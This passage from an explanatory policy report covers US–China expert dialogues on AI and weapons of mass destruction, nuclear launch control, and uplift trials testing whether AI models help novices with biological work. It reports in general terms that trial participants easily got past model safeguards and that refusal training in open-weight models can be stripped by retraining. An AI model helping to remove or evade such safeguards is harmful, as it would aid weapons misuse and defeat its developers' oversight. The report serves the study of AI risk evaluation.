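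State programmes have an official forum in the BWC, whose members set up a working group in 2022 to strengthen the treaty. CBW Events lists the group's tenth session for 7 to 11 December 2026. China says it wants a verification mechanism. The US under secretary for arms control told senators that officials were working to make an AI verification system for the treaty a reality "in the very near term" (DiNanno, 2026, *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department*). The joint texts could reasonably leave state programmes to diplomats, but earlier negotiations on verification failed, and the Livermore participants concluded that the treaty had proved incapable of handling suspicions about its most powerful members. Leaving the problem to the BWC may therefore mean that nobody deals with it.

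The line between state and non-state attackers is not very firm either. Qi Haotian, another contributor to the Brookings collection, notes that models, data and skilled people constantly move between government and private hands. The Livermore participants mentioned that states increasingly use proxies, groups that fight on their behalf, which might make biological weapons easier for terrorists to obtain. NTI and CACDA do not define a non-state actor, so they leave open whether a proxy counts. The English and Chinese versions of the London statement, published two months later, differ on nearly the same question.

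Starting with non-state actors makes sense because it is something these particular people could usefully agree on. It should not be read as their ranking of the dangers, and NTI and CACDA could easily have guarded against that reading. INHR asked governments to reaffirm the norm against biological weapons and strengthen the BWC, and still found endorsers in China, the United States and, in one version, Russia. NTI and CACDA do not mention the treaty, although both their governments say they want it to be stronger.

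## What have the dialogues said about nuclear and chemical weapons?

On nuclear arms, Chinese and American experts have mostly discussed the danger that a government might let an AI system take part in deciding to use weapons it already has. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The joint texts on biology are about people who might use AI to make a weapon, but the experts have written very little about AI helping someone build a nuclear weapon, and even less about chemical weapons.

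### Building a bomb and deciding to use one

The two nuclear questions, weapons design and launch control, are easy to confuse, partly because the statements on them came out close together. In March 2024, the Beijing signatories said that no AI system should substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction. A few weeks later, Brookings and Tsinghua University announced their experts' agreement that humans should control nuclear launches. Fu Ying signed the Beijing statement and helped lead the talks with Brookings.

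The two positions hardly overlap. An AI system that helped a terrorist group design a warhead would cross the Beijing line but have no part in a launch decision. A warning system whose false alarm led a president to fire would not cross that line, because the president's country already had its warheads. Different people would also have to act on each position. Companies that train AI models can stop them from explaining weapon design, but only the few governments with nuclear arms can decide how those arms are launched.

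The joint texts contain nothing on nuclear design beyond half a sentence in the Beijing statement. The topics Brookings suggested for official talks in 2024 included AI that helps people develop dangerous pathogens but not AI that helps them build a nuclear bomb. One likely reason is that a nuclear terrorist would also need enriched uranium or plutonium, which governments guard and AI can't supply. Another is that experts from rival nuclear powers could hardly discuss which design details matter without revealing some of them.

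### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

The dialogue grew out of a conference that Tsinghua hosted in July 2019. People from Brookings asked Fu whether the two sides could talk about AI and national security, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua recalled in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). The experts first met in Beijing in October 2019 and had held 14 rounds of talks by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026).

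John Allen, a retired Marine general who was then president of Brookings, helped lead the early rounds with Fu. Colin Kahl, an under secretary of defense in the Biden administration, later headed the American delegation. Xiao said the Chinese side draws on nearly 30 experts, though not all attend each time.

Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue at Brookings, feared an arms race in which each country cut corners to keep up because it assumed the other did not understand how AI fails. So before the early rounds, each side wrote memos on how AI systems go wrong. Meserole thought the memos were among the most useful things the group did, because they weakened the argument that the other side was too ignorant to be careful.

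The participants also worked through imagined crises. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, wrote scenarios in which an accident could have happened to either country, so that nobody had to defend their own government. At in-person meetings, the experts sometimes played on mixed teams. Even the first scenarios included AI and nuclear use, and Schneider was surprised that the group could discuss them.

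For the first 15 months, the group kept its findings confidential. Fu and Allen (2020) published the first results in *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI*. The experts had discussed targets that AI weapons should never attack, human oversight, limits on training data, and international norms. They agreed that AI weapons should comply with international law and operate under appropriate human oversight, and that the talks should continue. The Chinese side also proposed grading weapons on five levels of autonomy. Neither Fu nor Allen mentioned control of nuclear launch, so if the experts had agreed on it, they had not yet said so publicly.

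According to Brookings, the two teams agreed in the spring of 2024 that the final decision to use nuclear weapons must stay under human control, and that humans rather than AI systems must be responsible for it. The dialogue has not made a more specific public proposal on nuclear launch.

Its best-known product is a glossary of AI terms, published in August 2024. The two teams set out the definitions that each government's agencies already used, so that readers could compare them, rather than writing shared ones. This is why Brookings could announce a glossary while Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) reported a year later that the two sides had not agreed on one. According to the same article, the American terms did not include "meaningful human control", a concept the Chinese experts had begun to define. The two presidents had therefore affirmed "human control" over nuclear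 weapons when their countries' experts had no common definition of it.

Members of both delegations also contributed to *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, in which Sisson proposed ranking the risks of military AI as a starting point for discussion. A response published by Tsinghua University's security centre, CISS, welcomed the proposal and called for clear red lines on national security that both countries recognise.

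### Military AI in the INHR dialogue

The dialogue that led to INHR's recommendations on biology was mainly about military AI. After almost two years, its American, Chinese, Indian and European experts completed a paper on how armed forces should test such systems, which is summarised in CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024). Its 22 practices include using test data as close as possible to real operations and checking a system again before it goes into a new setting. It also recommends that states treat uncertain effects as a reason for caution until they have more experience.

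Under one practice, testers should identify catastrophic errors and how to prevent them, "especially in the case of strategic command and control systems". That phrase normally covers the networks leaders use to control nuclear forces, but the summary does not use the word "nuclear", and none of the practices reserves a launch decision for humans. The practices would still help a leader who had kept that decision, because it is hard to control a system without knowing how it fails.

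### What Biden and Xi affirmed

When Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, they affirmed the need "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024) contains almost the same words. This was the first time China had made such a statement, according to The Public's Radio's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024).

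The American account also has a sentence on developing military AI prudently and responsibly. The first Chinese account leaves this out, but a ministry spokesperson included it a few hours later in a fuller version, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), so the omission may mean little. Lowy Institute's *Reading between the lines* gave more weight to the placement of the nuclear commitment, which came last in the main body of the first Chinese account, and suggested that this might reflect earlier reports of the United States pushing a reluctant China.

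The sentence covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the warning systems that alert a leader to an attack or the software that suggests how to respond. The presidents did not define human control or arrange for anyone to verify it. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, presented the agreement as a first step and admitted that the incoming Trump administration had given no assurance of keeping it.

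### Did the experts prepare the statement?

Some people involved in the dialogue claim much of the credit. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* describes the five years of talks with Tsinghua as the "groundwork" for the presidents' decision. Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation paid for much of the dialogue, attributed the progress to the glossary. Kahl was more careful, saying only that the experts had agreed on human control and that the presidents had then "endorsed this principle".

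The timing is consistent with these claims, since the experts published their view about seven months before Lima. But the American government had already endorsed the idea in early 2023, when it issued a declaration urging states to keep ultimate human control over nuclear weapons, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *The Promise and Peril of AI*. The experts could have influenced Washington privately before then, but nobody has offered evidence that they did.

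China's public position changed in 2024, but the timing gives less support to the idea that the experts influenced it. At the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), a reporter pointed out that China had recently refused to sign a text from a meeting in Seoul that ruled out AI in nuclear launches. The refusal came months after the Chinese experts had accepted human control. China may have objected to some other part of the text, or preferred to make the commitment directly to Washington. When asked how China had come to change its position, Sullivan said only that the two countries had not agreed on this at their summit a year earlier and now did.

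The similar wording is weak evidence that the presidents drew on the experts' statement, because there are only so many ways to express the idea. The presidents also left out the experts' requirement that humans be responsible for the decision as well as in control of it.

Kahl had held a senior post in Biden's Pentagon, and Fu had been a vice foreign minister, so either could have passed the idea of human control to people in office. But Kahl also knew the administration's thinking, and Fu presumably had some sense of what Beijing would accept, so the experts may have agreed on human control because both governments were already close to it.

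Sullivan did not credit the dialogue when he announced the agreement. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua did not credit it either when discussing the agreement in the 2026 collection by Xiao and colleagues, although Tsinghua would share the credit. Sun described unofficial talks as a supplementary channel that can "eventually support" official ones. At the event where Kahl spoke, Xiao said the dialogue had met its original aims of communication and mutual understanding, but conceded that tension between the two countries had limited its progress.

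Five years of discussion quite plausibly made the idea familiar in Beijing and therefore easier to accept. The evidence for the stronger claim, that the dialogue laid the groundwork for the statement, is testimony from people with a stake in the dialogue's success. An official's account of receiving the idea from the experts, or a Chinese memo citing them, would be much better evidence.

### Whether the promise cost anything

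Christopher Ford, a former senior US arms control official, regards the Lima statement as "low-hanging fruit". In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, an essay first published by INHR, Ford (2026) argues that leaders are least likely to hand a computer the decision that matters most to their survival. Sullivan had conceded much of this when the statement was made, since he saw no imminent risk of anyone doing so.

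Sullivan replied that two nuclear powers have to start somewhere, and that the greater long-term risk was that they would fail to agree on anything about AI or nuclear weapons. His argument has some force, because China had refused the Seoul text only weeks before. If Beijing gave up nothing by making the promise, it is hard to see why it took so long to make it. MIRI lists the statement among its evidence that China is willing to coordinate on AI.

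Ford also gives two reasons to think the promise might require a concession after all. The first is that the Soviet Union built an automatic system, known as Perimeter or "Dead Hand". It was apparently designed to launch the remaining arsenal if sensors confirmed nuclear strikes on Soviet territory and the system lost contact with the military leadership. Ford believes Russia still has it. Sun would like Russia, Britain and France to adopt the principle too, which might require Russia to give up or change an existing weapon system.

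Ford's other reason concerns a nuclear war already under way. Each side would want to destroy the other's remaining missiles before they could be launched, and speed would matter more than judgement. Ford sees some logic in full automation at that stage, but admits it would be inconsistent with what the presidents affirmed. The promise could also become harder to keep as AI improves. Schneider pointed out that leaders will delegate large decisions once they believe, rightly or wrongly, that a system is capable enough, and AI systems are now far more capable than they were at the time of the Lima meeting.

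Even if the promise requires countries to give something up, it may address the wrong danger. In September 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, saw a warning that five American missiles were on their way. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the sensors. Petrov thought a real attack would be much larger and did not recommend retaliation. Suppose an AI system had classified the same signals as a genuine attack and listed possible responses for a president who had a few minutes to choose. The president would have kept control of the decision, as the Lima statement requires, but might still have started a war over a false alarm.

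Ford gives an example of how this can happen in conventional warfare. According to press reports, operators of Project Maven, a Pentagon system that identifies targets, approved its suggestions in rapid succession. The system reportedly let one person sign off on as many as 80 targets an hour, compared with 30 without it. Ford cannot tell from outside whether the operators were checking the targets properly.

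AI may still have a role in nuclear decisions. Ford thinks it could help a president who has only minutes and a short list of prepared plans, for instance by working out an alternative that spares certain targets. Sun calls a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications "unrealistic" and proposes that the two countries go through each step of a nuclear decision and identify where AI should be off limits. That would demand more than the Lima agreement, because each side would have to explain how its own system works. Before Trump's visit to Beijing, CNAS (2026) made a related proposal to move talks on AI in nuclear operations to working-level experts. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* would go further and require military officials to report regularly on their use of AI in nuclear operations, with independent audits.

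Ford is more worried about conventional war. An AI system that selects targets to win such a war quickly might recommend bombing a command post that also controls nuclear missiles. The other side could conclude that a nuclear attack had begun and fire first. The Brookings article that credits the Track II talks raises a similar concern and proposes extending the ban on AI starting a nuclear war to conventional strikes on nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) also argues that the fear of AI launching missiles distracts from more realistic threats.

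### The understanding reported in November 2026

On 20 November 2026, after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, reported a broader understanding than the one reached in Lima two years earlier. He told the broadcaster CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". "SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. Neither government included the agreement in a written statement after the talks, so the public knows of it only through Bessent's remarks.

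Bessent's remarks are inconsistent about what the agreement covers. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first refers to "any" military decision and then to "major" military actions and operations. The difference matters for existing weapons, such as the guns on some warships that automatically shoot down incoming missiles because a human would be too slow. A rule covering any military decision would forbid automatic firing, while a rule about major operations would probably allow it.

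Bessent also spoke of humans being "involved", which is weaker than the "control" that Biden and Xi affirmed. An officer who approves a computer's list without reading it is involved in the decision but does not control it. The reported understanding covers far more decisions than the Lima statement but may require less of the humans who make them. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

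The unofficial talks had also discussed this subject. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams had affirmed human oversight of AI weapons by 2020, and in June 2026 Sun suggested extending the nuclear principle to other strategic weapons. But Sun wanted unofficial experts to work out the definitions first, and there is no sign that anyone did so before Shenzhen. Bessent did not mention any unofficial dialogue, and there is no written text to compare with the experts' proposals.

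### Chemical weapons

The joint texts contain little about chemical weapons beyond brief mentions. The Beijing statement refers to the Chemical Weapons Convention but adds nothing specific to chemistry. In INHR's text, the heading of the section on international cooperation mentions "AI x chem-bio threats", but all four recommendations under it concern biology or contact between governments about AI and biology. The London statement and the February 2026 statement by NTI and CACDA contain no chemical measures.

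This is odd for statements concerned largely with terrorism, because terrorists have had more success with chemical weapons than with biological ones. In 1995, after its attempts at biological attacks had failed, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway and killed more than a dozen people.

The drafters have not explained the gap, but the scale of the harm is probably part of the reason. INHR's recommendations cover only dangers that could have a global impact. A nerve agent can kill many people in one place, but it does not spread from person to person around the world as a virus can. The choice of participants also matters, because NTI and INHR brought together biosecurity specialists, who were unlikely to write a policy on chemical weapons.

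The participants may also have thought that the chemical weapons treaty needed less help because, unlike the biological one, it has inspectors. But the inspectors were set up to check declared weapons stocks and chemical plants, and they have no obvious way to discover that a chatbot is helping someone make a chemical weapon in a rented garage.

A chemical version of DNA screening would also be harder to design. Many chemical weapon ingredients have ordinary industrial uses and numerous suppliers, so sellers have less reason to suspect an order. But China and the United States already work together on a similar problem with illegal drugs. In Lima, Biden welcomed China's closure of companies and online platforms that supplied ingredients for these drugs, according to the White House. None of the joint texts proposes similar checks on chemical weapon ingredients.

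## Can anyone test whether an AI system crosses the weapons line?

Researchers can measure how much an AI system helps people with weapons-related work, and several teams have done so with volunteers. They can't determine from the results whether a system crosses the Beijing red line, because nobody has decided how much help would "substantially increase the ability of actors" to design a weapon. In the published trials, models from mid-2025 helped novices a great deal with biology tasks on a computer but did not clearly affect whether they completed the work in a laboratory. Today's models are much stronger, and anyone can download some of the best Chinese ones.

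### What a test has to settle first

A tester has to decide who the actors are, what they are trying to do, what they could manage without the AI system, and how much better they must do with it for the system to cross the line. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, set all four in advance for Amazon's trial of an unreleased model. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) In most of these domains, the actors were people who had passed at least one college course in a relevant science but had not finished a degree in it. Their task was to write a plan for an attack meant to harm at least 100 people or, in the nuclear case, for smuggling material across a border. The comparison group had the internet and an ordinary search engine.

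They required a statistically significant improvement of at least a tenth of the scoring scale. The improvement had to appear both when people wrote a plan from scratch with the model and when they used the model to improve a plan they already had.

Another team could reasonably have decided differently on every point. A trial with students reveals little about how much AI would help a trained microbiologist, whom the London signatories also wanted tested. It reveals even less about a government laboratory, which the word "actors" also covers. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) point out in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review of the evidence, that a state may gain relatively little because it starts from a high level. But a small gain could matter more to a state, which already has the specialists and equipment to use it.

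A test's result depends as much on what the comparison group is given as on who takes part. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, set novices eight groups of biology problems to solve on a computer, some with AI models and some with only the internet. AI helped with seven of the eight. The exception was a virology exercise in which everyone received the key scientific paper at the start. Novices with AI scored 53 per cent on it, and those without AI scored 58. The researchers suspect that paper had already supplied most of what the AI could have added. They had also left out part of the instructions by mistake, so this result is weak, but the same problem applies to other tests, because an AI system may help an attacker who has not found the right paper far more than one who has.

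### The same result, two verdicts

Suppose 100 novices use only the internet to attempt a harmless laboratory task that needs some of the same skills as making a weapon, and five finish. Another 100 also have an AI system, and ten finish. The success rate is twice as high with AI, but the difference is only five percentage points, and 90 of the 100 people with AI still fail.

Two governments could agree on every fact about the trial and still disagree about whether the system had crossed the line. One that took "substantially" to mean a doubling would rule that it had, while one that required a rise of ten percentage points, roughly Amazon's rule applied to success rates, would clear it.

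Neither a ratio nor a percentage-point difference is good enough alone. A ratio makes a rise from one in a million to two in a million look as serious as a rise from 5 per cent to 10 per cent. A percentage-point difference doesn't account for how many people might try. If 1,000 people attempted the task, a rise of five percentage points would mean 50 more successes, and with a contagious agent a single success could be a catastrophe. A sensible threshold therefore needs an estimate of how many people would attempt an attack, which a laboratory trial can't provide.

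The number of volunteers also matters. With 100 people in each group, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in four even if the AI system made no difference, so most statisticians would not call the result significant. With 1,000 in each group and the same percentages, chance would produce the gap less than once in 10,000 trials. With only ten in each group, there is about a one-in-five chance that nobody in either group would finish, and the developer could then report no uplift from a system that doubles the success rate.

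Published figures need the same care. Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, but that number is an odds ratio, which is the ratio of right to wrong answers in one group divided by the same ratio in the other. Accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent, which is about 12 percentage points, or three and a half times as high. The odds ratio is close to the simple ratio of success rates when success is rare (in the invented example it is 2.1), but the gap grows as success becomes more common. A rise from 50 per cent to 80 per cent gives an odds ratio of four, although the success rate is only 1.6 times as high.

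### What each kind of test can show

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) divides the usual methods into automated tests of the model, red-teaming by experts, and trials with people.

Automated tests are the cheapest, and most of them test knowledge, on which models now do very well. For its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection, a US developer of open-weight models, ran standard biology tests on 13 open-weight models. One test covers practical laboratory work with human pathogens that worry biosecurity specialists. Expert biologists answering questions in their own fields typically scored no more than 31 per cent, while the 13 models scored between 48 and 61 per cent.

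A high score shows that the model has the knowledge, but a novice may not be able to extract it. On a molecular biology test in Zhang and colleagues' study, the best model alone scored 49 per cent, while novices who could consult several models scored 25 per cent. The novices didn't always know what to ask, or which answer to trust when two models disagreed. A low score is not necessarily reassuring either, because the testers may not have tried hard enough to find out what the model could do.

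Newer automated tests give the model software tools and a multi-step task. Chan and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model wrote instructions that a laboratory robot followed to assemble pieces of DNA correctly. The main reason to think that knowledgeable models do not yet make novices dangerous is that novices lack hands-on skill. A robot could supply some of that skill to someone who has access to one.

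A successful red-teaming attempt proves that a model's safeguards can fail. But if the tester is a virologist, it doesn't show that the system would help people in general, because a virologist knows what to ask and notices wrong answers. Gupta and colleagues consider red-teaming good for finding failures but poor for measuring uplift.

Trials with people come closest to testing the Beijing wording, which is about what actors can do rather than what knowledge a model contains. They are also slow and expensive. Because nobody can run a trial with a real weapon, every trial uses a written plan or a harmless task instead, and someone then has to argue that the substitute is a fair one.

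### The largest laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial in a real laboratory up to that time. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and Sentinel Bio helped pay for it. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston with almost no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions, the volunteers worked alone on five tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless kind that doctors use in gene therapy.

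Seventy-seven participants, chosen at random, had access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with some of the usual safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Neither group received any training beyond laboratory safety, and the staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Chance could easily explain the difference. People with AI did better at growing cells, where 69 per cent succeeded compared with 55 per cent of those without it, a gap just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. They were also ahead on 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues later pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success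 on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a modest hindrance) to 2.62 (more than double).

The volunteers' experience helps explain the result. Both groups rated YouTube more useful than any single AI model, probably because a video shows what healthy cells look like and how to hold the equipment. The models often gave wrong answers about which DNA fragments to use, and a novice was unlikely to notice. By the end, the people with AI thought it was less helpful than they had in the second week, while the people without it had become more confident that it would have helped them.

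These models may still have given some uplift. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, but the work was much harder than they or their advisers expected. Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which is about the size of the effect in the invented example. The trial does make a very large effect, such as a tenfold increase in success, unlikely.

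The conditions were both easier and harder than a real attacker's. The volunteers had a fully equipped laboratory, and the organisers had already bought the materials, though the volunteers had to choose the right ones. But they could not study at home, and two-fifths of those with AI never gave a model a photograph of their work. The models have also improved a great deal since. Chan and colleagues cite a later analysis that argues such trials understate the danger because people exaggerate the importance of hands-on skill. Another small trial, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), ended with one more success among the people who had ChatGPT than among those who had only the internet, which is little to base a policy on.

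### Two newer trials

The newer trials tested written plans rather than laboratory work. In Amazon's trial, 527 participants produced usable plans. Specialists in the relevant sciences and in terrorism scored the plans without knowing who had used the model. By Amazon's criteria, the model gave material uplift only for radiological weapons.

The results for chemical weapons show why a test should not rely on a model's knowledge alone. Experts judged the model's instruction to be at expert level in 69 per cent of the chemical plans written with it, but those plans did not improve enough to meet the criteria. The criteria are also strict. An improvement had to meet several conditions at once, so the method avoids false alarms but misses some real effects.

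Reflection's trial was much smaller. Twenty people without a science education had five hours to write a plan for recreating a historical pandemic virus. Ten used a version of Beam, Reflection's model, and ten used Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. The Kimi users averaged 6.6 points and the Beam users 0.4, but 17 of the 20 scored zero, and one Kimi user scored 56. Without that person, the Kimi average would have been about 1.

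Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift. Its trial can't establish that, because no group used only the internet. The many scores of zero do suggest that most novices would make no progress with either model. But one person scored 56, and a biosecurity official would want to know whether that person would have done as well with a search engine.

| Trial | Participants | Task | Compared with | Result |
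|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, February 2026 | 57 novices, 47 of them with technical backgrounds | Biology problems on a computer | The internet | Accuracy up from about 5 to over 17 per cent |
| Hong and colleagues, February 2026 | 153 novices | Laboratory work with a harmless virus | The internet | 5.2 per cent finished with AI, 6.6 per cent without |
| Gupta and colleagues, July 2026 | 527 people with limited training | Written attack plans | The internet | Material uplift for radiological weapons only |
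| *Beam Model Technical Report*, November 2026 | 20 people without a science education | A written laboratory plan | Another AI model | Averages of 0.4 and 6.6; nearly all scored zero |

Reflection chose that comparison because it judges a new model by what it adds to the open models already available. That is reasonable for a company deciding whether to release one more model, but it is a poor basis for a red line. If every developer compares its model with the previous generation, each can truthfully report that its model adds only a little, while the help available to an attacker keeps growing. The Beijing text sets no baseline, so such a developer could still claim to comply.

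### Has any system crossed the line?

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for help with existing weapons and a higher one for help with novel ones. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), it treated that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that Anthropic's tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

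Anthropic's models are still below the higher threshold, which is the relevant one if the Beijing line covers only the design of weapons. But Anthropic already treats a model as having reached the lower threshold, which is the better match if the line covers everything the weapons treaties forbid.

Even then, the model might comply with the Beijing rule, which forbids an effect that Anthropic would say its safeguards prevent. Company thresholds usually trigger more protection rather than a prohibition. In 2025, Anthropic's own small trials showed notable uplift in planning how to acquire a biological weapon. According to Zhang and colleagues, this contributed to a stricter safety level for Claude Opus 4, which the company still released. Anthropic's argument depends on the safeguards working. The same study gives some reason to doubt that they do, since about 90 per cent of the participants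 with AI reported no difficulty getting past the safeguards of the models they used. Those were mid-2025 models, and companies have since had time to improve their safeguards.

Amazon's radiological result is the clearest published case of a developer finding that its own model failed a weapons test. The company then trained the model to resist the relevant requests, updated its content filters and repeated the test, which the model passed. The public therefore never had access to the version that failed. The failure also points to a small gap in the dialogues, whose joint texts contain nothing specific about radiological weapons.

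In the main Chinese assessment, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (July 2025), the Shanghai AI Laboratory reported that none of the Chinese and foreign models it tested had crossed a red line. For biology and chemistry, however, it could not rule out that most of them were in its "yellow zone", where a developer should strengthen safeguards and control access. Liu, Yu and colleagues tested newer models from Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu and others for the 2026 update, but only for five other risks, such as hacking and deception, so the update has no new result for biology or chemistry.

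More recent figures for Chinese models come from Reflection, which competes with their makers. On a practical virology test, China's GLM-5.2 scored highest of the 13 models, with 56 per cent, compared with 21 per cent for human experts. Reflection also tested the models on dangerous biology requests that they ought to refuse. Beam and two other models refused between 61 and 77 per cent of them. The other ten, including every Chinese model in the comparison, each refused 36 per cent or less. The refusal test used single questions and does not show whether the answers would have helped an attacker. Still, it is hard to argue that safeguards keep a model within the Beijing line if it answers most of the requests they should stop.

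The companies' conclusions are not directly comparable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers define their risk levels and thresholds differently, test at different intervals, and leave different margins between a worrying result and the threshold. Two companies could therefore test equally capable models and honestly report opposite results.

According to the published evidence, AI systems had crossed the line by the middle of 2025 if helping a novice with difficult biology on a screen counts as increasing the ability to design a weapon. If the line requires a demonstrated increase in what people can make, no public trial has shown that any system has crossed it, but the best of those trials could easily have missed a doubling.

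### A working group on how to test

In August 2026 NTI and Concordia AI launched a working group to make biological tests of AI easier to compare. According to NTI's announcement, the participants come from organisations in China, the European Union, Britain and the United States that develop or run such tests. SecureBio, a US non-profit that wrote several of the tests Reflection used, gives technical advice. The group goes further than the London and INHR texts, which ask governments to test, by bringing together people who do the testing.

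NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* explains that a result describes a particular system tested under a particular procedure. A tester who sets a model's reasoning effort to "high" rather than "max" may get a lower score, and reports do not always mention the setting. Even smaller details can matter. In Reflection's tests, the instructions gave models an answer format with a dollar sign as a placeholder. Some models copied the dollar sign, and the scoring software would have treated their answers as missing if Reflection had not corrected for it. A laboratory in another country that did not notice the problem would have judged the same models less knowledgeable, and perhaps safer.

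The group plans to produce a shared vocabulary, a list of research priorities and a standard template for reporting results. The template would let readers see when two laboratories had tested a model in different ways, but it would take further research to show whether the two tests measure the same ability.

In the most interesting planned exercise, participants take one finding and decide what a developer should do about it. If a Chinese and an American evaluator disagree about whether to release a model, the organisers want to know why. The disagreement is scientific only if the two read the evidence differently, and they may instead have different attackers in mind or accept different amounts of risk.

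Under its own rules, the group will not test or certify any model or advise on whether to release one, and it does not publish its list of members. Participants may discuss only information that is already lawfully public. They must not share the exact wording of test questions, ways around safeguards, or laboratory procedures.

There are good reasons for this secrecy. A detailed test of whether an AI system can help with a dangerous virus is partly a guide to what someone working on that virus needs to know. Published questions may also end up in the training data of the next model, which will then score well on them without being any more capable. An evaluator who reveals how a model failed may also be giving a rival country a method of attack. NTI's rules also exclude source code, model weights and unpublished technical data, probably because of export controls.

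But the group's rules prevent evaluators from running each other's unpublished questions, which would be the most direct way to settle a disagreement. Suppose evaluators in Shanghai and London test the same model and only one of them finds it dangerous. They can compare their published methods and suggest a new study, but if the difference lies in the unpublished questions, they may never find it. They could exchange the questions privately or through their governments, if both governments allowed it.

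### Why open weights make the line harder to enforce

A developer that keeps its model on its own computers can refuse requests, watch for suspicious users, close their accounts and withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, it can do none of this with the copies other people download. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, November 2026), from Concordia AI and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), examines, stage by stage, a set of safety procedures written for developers in general. It finds that many of them assume control over the model that a developer gives up by publishing the weights.

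Training a model to refuse is the main safeguard that remains when its weights are copied, and it is easy to remove. Retraining the model on a few harmful examples may be enough, and an attacker can get the model to write them. Retraining the largest models takes expensive computers and some expertise, so at first this risk comes mainly from well-resourced groups. But once one of them publishes its altered version, people with no special skill can download it.

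Tse and colleagues therefore argue that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one. They also argue that testers should try to remove an open model's safeguards before release, so that they can examine what a skilled attacker could turn it into. If Anthropic and Z.ai had models with the same knowledge of viruses, Anthropic might be able to offer its model safely while Z.ai could not safely publish the weights. Z.ai is known for its open models, so its support for this principle means more than a closed developer's would.

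Removing dangerous material before training, as the London signatories recommended, lasts longer because nobody can reactivate knowledge that a model never acquired. But an attacker can put some of that knowledge back through further training. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, left out viruses known to infect humans. Chan and colleagues report that other researchers then trained it on 110 such viruses and recovered a modest part of the missing ability. Many specialised tools of this kind are open too. In a survey cited in the same review, more than 60 per cent of the biological AI tools that the assessors considered potentially dangerous were fully open-source.

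Developers can also release a model in stages. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3, a release that AI Safety in China covered in September 2026. Citing the risk of misuse, the company first gave the model to vetted security partners, then offered it more widely through its own service, and published the weights last. A staged release gives testers time to find problems while the developer can still stop the release, but once the weights are published, the model is as open as any other open-weight model. In Reflection's comparison, GLM-5.3 had the highest score on a test of knowledge relevant to chemical weapons, and it was among the models that refused few of the dangerous biology requests.

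Open weights make testing easier because outside researchers can remove a model's refusals themselves and test what information it can provide. With a closed model, they depend on the access the company grants. Tse and colleagues point out that an open model adds little danger if it can only do what other cheap, available tools already do. They would accept lighter checks for models well behind the most capable ones. That is sensible for a single release, but they concede that many small increases in danger can add up to a large one.

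Enforcement has to happen before a model is published. The Ditchley signatories wanted every copy shut down, and nobody can do that after publication. Tse and colleagues accept that if a published model later proves too dangerous, the rest of society must respond, for instance through companies that check DNA orders.

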